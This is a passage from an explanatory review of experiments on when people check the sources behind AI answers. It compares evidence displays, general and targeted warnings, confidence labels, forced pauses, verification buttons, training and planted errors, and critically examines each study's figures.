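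In *Show me the evidence*, Greta Warren and colleagues made the source much easier to reach. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's prediction of whether it was true and a score for how certain the system was. Half the predictions were wrong. Participants could open two short passages of evidence with buttons on the same screen, without leaving the page or searching a long document. The correlation of .425 between trust and following the AI, mentioned earlier, comes from this experiment.

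Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims. For each claim, they chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Those who chose research didn't have to do it, so the choice took no extra effort.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw only the prediction and the certainty score. Another also saw an explanation of why the system reached its verdict, and the third saw an explanation of what made it more or less certain. Both explanations quoted the evidence.

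| Measure | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both passages for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions that people said they based on the evidence | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Right predictions used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong predictions used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| d′ of the decisions (derived) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations caused the share who opened every passage to fall by more than 25 percentage points, probably because people had already learned much of what was in the passages from the quotations in the explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people also opened sources slightly less often when they had an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .086).

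Reading less of the evidence did no measurable harm. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's predictions, and were about equally good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations had increased over-reliance in several earlier experiments, but Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations focused on the evidence make errors easier to spot. One participant described finding mistakes in the AI's logic by reading its explanation.

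But the experiment doesn't show that displaying evidence reduces over-reliance, because every group could open the passages. Participants still used 36% of the wrong predictions. This is well below the 68% to 83% of wrong answers that people accepted from Theta, but the rates aren't directly comparable because Theta's users had to pick one of two answers, while these participants could opt for more research whenever they were unsure.

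Participants chose more research for 64% of wrong predictions and 27% of right ones, a difference of 38 points. They discriminated far better than Theta's users did when opening sources, but most of them had read the evidence before choosing. The result suggests that people can tell a good prediction from a bad one fairly well after reading the evidence, but it doesn't suggest that they know when to read it.

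People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (r = .26) and the evidence less (r = −.29, as mentioned earlier). The paper also lists a negative correlation between trust and following the AI in each of the three groups, which contradicts the positive overall correlation of .425. The three negative correlations average −.29, so they are probably mislabeled correlations between trust and use of evidence.

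### What each display leaves to the user

The displays in these experiments leave the user different amounts of checking to do. The table compares them with a fourth display, a highlight in the full document.

| Display | What the user still has to do | What the user can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Open the document, find the relevant part, read it and compare it with the claim | Anything on pages they don't reach |
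| Hover preview | Decide from an address, title or short extract whether the page is worth opening | Almost everything on the page |
| Quoted passage beside the claim | Read the passage and compare it with the claim | Exceptions, qualifications and contradictions elsewhere in the document |
| Highlighted span in the full document | Read the span and enough of the surrounding text to understand it | Relevant parts that have no highlight |

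None of these experiments assigned people at random to different displays, so they can't show which one works best.

A quoted passage is the easiest kind of evidence to check, but the model whose claim is in question has usually chosen it, and even an accurate quotation can mislead. One claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate the energy that went into building it. A social media post had taken this from a longer passage and left out the explanation that followed, that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

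A quotation can also lose its attribution. For a claim about background checks on gun buyers, one of two passages reported that Democrats opposing a constitutional amendment in Iowa had cited a poll showing strong support for such checks. The AI's explanation quoted the finding without mentioning the Democrats and treated it as corroborating the poll in the other passage. The two passages may well have described the same poll, but someone who read only the explanation would have had no reason to suspect this.

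Excerpts often appear without the author's name. The researchers removed source names so that participants' opinions of the sources would not affect the results, and told participants to assume the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants still complained about the missing names and tried to guess a passage's reliability from its style. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

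In one case they had a better clue. The AI wrongly predicted that the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" was true, but the first passage included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags", which was enough to expose the error. Both passages were also written by companies praising their own plastic-free tea. An excerpt can show that a claim misreports its source, but the reader may need the rest of the page to see that the source is selling a product.

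A short excerpt could refute the sentence about the 212 controls but could not confirm it. A program that searches for the passage closest in wording to the claim will probably return the sentence in the report's summary that makes the same claim. The CSIRO experiment chose its passages this way, which may be why participants who saw them tended to reject complex answers.

Reading the excerpt may still be worthwhile. If it costs the manager 2 and would expose 20% of errors, then with 5,000 at stake it is worth reading whenever p is above 0.2%. But if p starts at 12%, an excerpt that shows no error lowers it only to about 10%, still well above the 5% threshold for reading the report. A manager who stops at the excerpt because it feels like a check gives up a further net saving of about 190 on average.

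Highlighting a span in the full document lets users read the surrounding context, but its value depends on what is highlighted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, describes programs that delete or mask a word and measure how much the model's output changes. The words that change it most are highlighted. This can show which words influenced the model, but those may not be the words the user needs. If the nine untested controls had no effect on the model's output, they would not be highlighted, and a manager who read only the highlights would make the same mistake as the model.

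Highlights of single words can also hide how one part of a text relates to another. Some methods therefore link pairs of phrases, as did the explanations of uncertainty in Warren and colleagues' experiment. For the windmill claim, the system linked "invested in building" in the claim to "expended to" in the evidence and marked them as agreeing, which hardly helps anyone judge the claim. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

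### Why opening rates differ so much

The headline figures measure different things. People using Theta opened at least one link for 22% to 28% of answers, while 64% of people in Warren and colleagues' experiment opened everything. The next table compares the experiments on the same terms where possible.

| Experiment | What counted as opening | Share of answers | People who never did | People who always did |
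|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 10% | 58% | Not reported |
| Kim and colleagues, online | Clicking at least one of three links | 26% | 61% | 15% |
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud | Clicking a source | 64% | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Show me the evidence* | Opening a passage in the same window | Not reported | 1% | 64% (both passages) |

On comparable measures, the gap is even larger than in the headline figures. 15% of Theta's users opened at least one link every time, whereas 64% of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both passages every time.

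Ease of access probably explains part of this gap. The passages were short and opened in the same window, so participants did not have to load another website or search for the relevant part. Most web links take more effort, and people click the links in Google's AI summaries about 1% of the times a summary appears.

Warren and colleagues' task also encouraged people to look at the evidence. Participants were told to evaluate the AI's output carefully, shown how to open the evidence, and given a practice example. After every claim, they were asked what information they had based their decision on, with "evidence" as one of the options, so from the second claim on they knew to expect the question. Ding and colleagues' participants only had to rate their trust in answers to their own questions, and nothing depended on whether those answers were right.

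A small change in the task can affect what people read. In a small pilot, Warren and colleagues asked volunteers whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The volunteers often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked instead whether to use the AI's prediction and added a five-minute limit, after which people paid more attention to the AI.

The subject of a question may have less effect than expected on whether people check the source. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked links only about 7% of the time on health questions. But participants in an experiment rarely face the consequences of a wrong answer, so people making a real medical decision may check more often.

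Kim and colleagues' two studies both presented sources as links, but their results show how much the setting can matter. People who thought aloud on a video call opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The studies differed in other ways, and the think-aloud study had only 16 participants, but the researchers warn that thinking aloud can change how people behave. Given this 38-point gap, we can't attribute the high opening rate in Warren and colleagues' experiment to the display alone.

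## Do warnings, confidence labels, forced pauses or training improve the decision?

A good link makes checking easier. Most other designs try to change people's thinking before they decide whether to check. A warning or confidence label should change their estimate of p, the chance that an endorsement is wrong. A reminder of responsibility should raise L, the loss they expect from a mistake. Forced questions and delays should make people think before they accept. Any of these can reduce over-reliance just by making people doubt everything, so a good test also has to count the correct answers people reject.

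### Warnings that apply to every answer

ChatGPT shows the same notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", with right and wrong answers, so the notice can't show which claims to check. It could still help someone who underestimates the error rate, but it can also lead to too much checking. Suppose 20 of 1,000 endorsements are wrong, but after reading the notice the manager believes 60 are. Checking looks worthwhile at a 6% error rate, so the manager checks all 1,000, spending 200,000 to prevent losses of 80,000.

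Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. For each of three written cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was right. They switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

The estimate is imprecise, as its 95% interval is compatible with a switching rate from about 8% to about 32% with the notice. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research, which left little room for a warning to reduce that weight further. Each case was designed to fit both diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether the notice helps people tell right advice from wrong.

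Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more encouraging result. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT (the US law school admission test) and estimate the contents of jars in two photos. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a third got an argument for an answer without the answer itself. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

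| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

The reminder was the only design that reduced over-reliance without making people reject more right advice. But this result comes from two questions and is only just significant (p = .04), and the reminder didn't clearly help on the jars. The researchers had also asked people not to look anything up, so the reminder can't have led anyone to a source and at most made them reread the question. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed message to lose its effect as people get used to it.

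*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) similarly found that a warning lowered people's accuracy ratings for text a model had made up but not for genuine text. A useful warning should have this effect, but rating a text's accuracy is a different task from deciding whether to open its source.

A warning can also increase checking without improving decisions. In the 2023 hiring experiment *Check the box!*, 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one for each job. The researchers warned one group that such systems make mistakes and told them to check all the relevant information.

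For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they opened more transcripts of a chatbot's interviews with applicants, although the errors were visible in the applicants' profiles, not in the transcripts. They chose no better, picking an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. The warned group still rated their own decisions more highly. The control group's scores were already close to the maximum and each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

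Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the designs they examined. They also cite an experiment in which drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

### Warnings about where a model fails

A more specific warning could help the manager choose which endorsements to check. Suppose a developer warns that its model often misses exceptions in appendices, and 100 of the manager's 1,000 endorsements depend on an appendix. If those 100 include 12 of the 20 errors, checking them costs 20,000 and saves 48,000. Fewer than 1% of the remaining endorsements are wrong, so the manager should accept them without checking.

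In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested warnings about the kinds of items an AI handles badly, using 225 people and a simulated AI. Participants sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, satellite images by type of scene, or photos of birds by species. Each judged 30 items, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. Seven of those errors fell into two groups that the AI handled badly, such as photos of two similar woodpeckers. Some participants saw a warning on every item in those groups. The warning gave either the AI's accuracy on similar items or the two classes the AI confused.

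The warnings appeared on seven of the AI's eight wrong answers and only three of its 22 right ones. A user who checked exactly the flagged items would have a d′ of about 2.2, higher than the selective user's in the earlier examples.

People made surprisingly little use of this clue. People with the AI and the warnings were more accurate on reviews and birds than people working without AI. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without warnings. Of the six groups of items with warnings, woodpeckers were the only one where accuracy improved significantly over the AI alone. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the experiment as showing better error verification across all three tasks.

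One likely reason is that knowing an answer is probably wrong doesn't always reveal the right one. A warning that the AI confuses two woodpeckers points to the alternative, and people who could tell the birds apart corrected the mistake. In principle, the warnings on reviews did the same. The AI judged only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks correctly, so anyone who reversed its verdict on those reviews would have been right 80% of the time. Participants don't seem to have worked this out, at least at first. Their accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review they judged, so some may have learned to use the warnings.

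The manager can look up the right answer in the appendix, whereas these participants had no source to open. Targeted warnings might therefore work better for claims with a source than they did for birds and reviews, but this experiment didn't test that.

### What "high confidence" means to users

Confidence labels are warnings that vary from answer to answer. If they track accuracy, they can show people which claims to check. Greta Warren, who led the *Show me the evidence* experiment, also led a larger project on these labels. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151.

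The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they interpreted confidence differently. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

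One interviewee took a high-confidence label to mean that the checking was already done: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another planned to use the label to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Only the second would be using it as the designers presumably intended.

The mock-ups used 85% as an example of high confidence. If that means an 85% chance of being right, the chance that the claim is wrong, p, is 15%, which is three times the manager's threshold for checking. A manager who takes "high confidence" to mean "already verified" would accept the claim without reading the report. So even an accurate label can lead to the wrong decision, because whether 85% is high enough depends on the stakes and how much effort checking takes. A designer who doesn't know those can't choose the right cut-off for "high".

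The interviewees also wanted sources alongside the labels, preferably with the relevant excerpt, although one admitted they probably wouldn't open a link if they were in a rush.

Almost all of the 1,000 people in the survey, American adults who use AI at least monthly, said they verify chatbot answers at least some of the time. Only 39 said they never do, and 14 said they always do. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and looking at what other people had said. The least common were asking a chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

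The most common reason people gave for verifying was to make sure their own information was accurate (58.5%). Another 52.2% wanted to be accurate before sharing something with others, and 38.9% mentioned high stakes. When asked whether they check only if an answer seems obviously false, they averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale, close to neutral. These are self-reports, and people have reported opening sources much more often than click records show.

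### A label that mattered as much as the truth

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the usual dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. For example, one recommended watering the snake plant every day, and another multiplied the force on the block by its mass instead of dividing.

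Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw sources, a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, or sources with confident or hesitant wording. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants who saw a confidence label rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.62. They rated answers labelled high-confidence 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. The label carried no information, but it changed ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

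The labels had much the same effect on ratings of right and wrong answers, which is a change in bias. This was partly inevitable, because the labels were random and couldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures suggest that if every right answer had carried a high label and every wrong one a low label, the gap in ratings between them would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15. That is still only about a third of a standard deviation, although people might pay more attention to labels that had proved reliable.

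No two indicator designs differed significantly in how accurate people thought the answers were. Interviewees had mostly preferred percentages, but in the experiment, initial trust was lowest for percentages.

After participants learned whether the chatbot had been right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 when it was right. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further after high confidence than after low confidence, and suggest that confident mistakes are especially damaging to trust. The larger drop may be partly because people who had seen high confidence tended to start with more trust and so had more to lose.

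Participants in the experiment couldn't look anything up, and the researchers measured their opinions rather than whether they checked sources. We therefore don't know whether the interviewee who would skip the check after seeing "high confidence" is typical.

### Hedged wording and highlighted passages

A model's answer can also include a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which such hedges affected both trust and reliance, but the effects depended heavily on the exact phrasing. Hedges can help people choose what to check only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident people were and how often the model was right.

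Hedging has at most a small effect on checking in real conversations. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed the chatbot in 28.7% of their replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. When an answer contained uncertain wording, users were slightly more likely to ask for support than to argue. But they asked the same chatbot for that support, and Biswas and Lin could not see whether anyone opened a source. A model may also hedge more on difficult questions, where users would have asked for support anyway.

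Highlighting the words a model is uncertain about should show readers where to look. Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, in strong red below about 37% and in pink below about 61%. However, a model can give a word a low probability because there are several good ways to phrase a correct statement, and it can give high probabilities to the words of a false one.

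In the logic task, highlighting cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 38%, but it also appeared to cut the share of right advice they followed, from 66% to 52%. The second drop wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, it matters more when the model is usually right. If 90 of 100 pieces of advice were right, highlighting would lead people to reject about 13 more of the right ones and about two more of the wrong ones.

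People who saw highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence. Across the whole logic task, participants' confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly, so a rise in confidence was a poor sign that they had used the advice well.

### Making people work before they accept

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call the equivalent steps in software cognitive forcing functions. Their best-known early test with AI advice is a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca and colleagues. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but that people often found the most effective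 versions frustrating or cumbersome.

One common kind of forced pause makes people answer before they see the AI's answer, which gives them something to compare it with. All participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and those who saw ordinary advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answers. Answering first is not enough to prevent over-reliance, but every group did it, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

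The manager would have to guess how many controls the auditors had tested if made to answer first. It would be more useful to require the manager to open the table before seeing the model's verdict.

Another design leaves out the AI's final answer, so people have to work out what the advice implies. On the logic questions, this reduced over-reliance about as much as highlighting did. On the jars, people had to finish a calculation to find the AI's estimate, and many seem to have ignored it. The share who moved towards the AI's estimate fell from 85% to 57% when it was worse than their own, and from 91% to 67% when it was better. People were no better at telling good advice from bad, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took over their first answer.

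Ghosh and colleagues used questions instead. They gave 214 people writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. In the simple comparison, over-reliance was significantly lower with these questions than with the what-if questions, but not significantly lower than with no questions. In an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were 55% lower for the assumptions group than for the group without questions, which appears to be the opposite of what the researchers conclude.

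That second analysis may contain a labelling mistake. Compared with the simple figures, it reverses the order of all four groups and implies that people did better, not worse, on the drafts with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had modelled the chance of a wrong judgement and labelled it as the chance of a right one. In that case the questions about assumptions did help. Until someone resolves the conflict, this experiment is weak evidence on whether those questions help.

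Participants preferred the what-if questions, which had the highest over-reliance rate. User ratings are therefore an unreliable way to choose between these designs, though a company can't ignore them when deciding what to build.

### A button that does the checking

A verification tool lowers c by offering a quick check next to the answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

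Some people saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Those who checked the answer were less likely to accept the false claims.

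People found false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational, and the researchers present the button as a way to counter this. It probably helps, but people who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, and McVerry doesn't report their results separately from those of people who had to click. Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether the button would also make people doubt correct answers.

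A button like this may return only a verdict, which gives the user a second endorsement that may share the first one's mistakes. If it instead opens the relevant passage of the source, it works more like the evidence buttons in *Show me the evidence*.

### Responsibility and the form of the data

In the hiring experiment, the researchers also told one group that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that the decision was theirs, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. These participants reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.5 against 2.6 out of 5), but they did not check significantly more, and their choices were no better.

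Earlier studies had more positive results. *Check the box!* cites flight-simulator experiments in which making people responsible for their performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Two-person crews, however, were as prone to the bias as individuals. In one of these experiments, people who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it.

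The students were choosing among imaginary applicants, so the responsibility may have felt artificial. Someone who signs a real approval could lose their job over it. But a person who fears blame may check claims that are easy to defend instead of those most likely to be wrong, or reject a good supplier to be safe. The hiring experiment had too few participants to settle whether responsibility helps.

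The researchers also varied how much the dashboard summarised. Some participants saw one overall score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For the first job, people with separate ratings spent 181 seconds on the opening screen, compared with 106 seconds for those with one score. They didn't open more of the underlying pages or make better choices. Similarly, a model that splits its verdict on an audit report into several parts may give the manager more to read without making them more likely to check the appendix.

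### Training

Training might teach people both how often models fail and how to check. One demonstrated failure during training made the Berlin control-room students check more, but courses about AI usually cover much more than that. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task. The paper describes the effect as short-term, with no expectation that such a workshop would produce lasting expertise.

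People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

The trial provides only limited evidence against training. Every physician had taken the course, so it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Even a physician who spotted every error would probably score lower with bad suggestions than with good ones, because good suggestions help. A better test would randomly assign the training, then give everyone a mix of right and wrong advice.

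### Planted errors and random spot checks

A company could plant errors among the endorsements its staff review, and reveal each one before it affects a real decision. Airport screening software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted errors keep mistakes from becoming so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. They also help the company measure how well staff choose which claims to check, because it knows which planted claims are wrong.

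Suppose a reviewer opens the source for 15 of 20 planted errors and for one in eight of the other claims. That is promising, but with only 20 errors, the reviewer's true rate of checking errors could plausibly be anywhere between 53% and 89%. The measurement also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble a model's real mistakes. If the planted errors are easier to spot, reviewers may learn to catch those and miss the real ones.

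In a random spot check, someone checks a small random sample of endorsed claims, however convincing they look. This is a poor way to catch errors when they are rare. At the manager's costs, 50 checks cost 10,000 but prevent only 4,000 in losses on average if 2% of endorsements are wrong. However, like the ten checks a year in the earlier example, they can reveal that a model has got worse, and a larger sample does this more reliably. If a check has an 80% chance of catching a wrong endorsement, the chance that 50 checks find three or more errors is about 5% when 2% of endorsements are wrong and about 87% when 12% are wrong.

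The evidence for using planted errors or random checks with AI endorsements is indirect. In one of the Berlin experiments, students who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis early on accepted a later wrong one less often than the other students did. This supports planting errors, but the session lasted only two hours and the aid was simulated. Random checks were part of the cut-off procedure described earlier, which did well in tests. Neither result shows how reviewers at work would respond over months, or whether they would start to reject more right answers.

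### How the designs compare

The table counts wrong advice that people resisted as an error caught, even if they never opened a source.

| Design | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | More in some experiments, no change in others | Usually no clear change | Several experiments with mixed results |
| Warning about known weak spots | More in one of six groups of items | No clear change | One experiment with a simulated AI |
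| Confidence label | Not measured; low labels slightly reduced belief in wrong answers | Not measured; low labels reduced belief in right answers about as much | One large experiment with random labels |
| Highlighted uncertain words | More on logic questions | Probably more | One experiment |
| Advice without the final answer | More | More when the answer took effort to work out | One experiment |
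| Questions about the AI's plan | Unclear | No clear change | One experiment with conflicting analyses |
| Verification button | More among people who used it | Not tested | One experiment in which every answer was wrong |
| Reminder of responsibility | No clear change in hiring; more in flight simulators | Not measured separately | One small experiment and older research |
| AI literacy training | Unknown | Unknown | One trial without an untrained group, one short workshop |
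| Planted errors | Probably more | Unknown | Indirect, from a simulated control room |
| Random spot checks | Few when errors are rare | Unknown | Calculation and tests without human reviewers |
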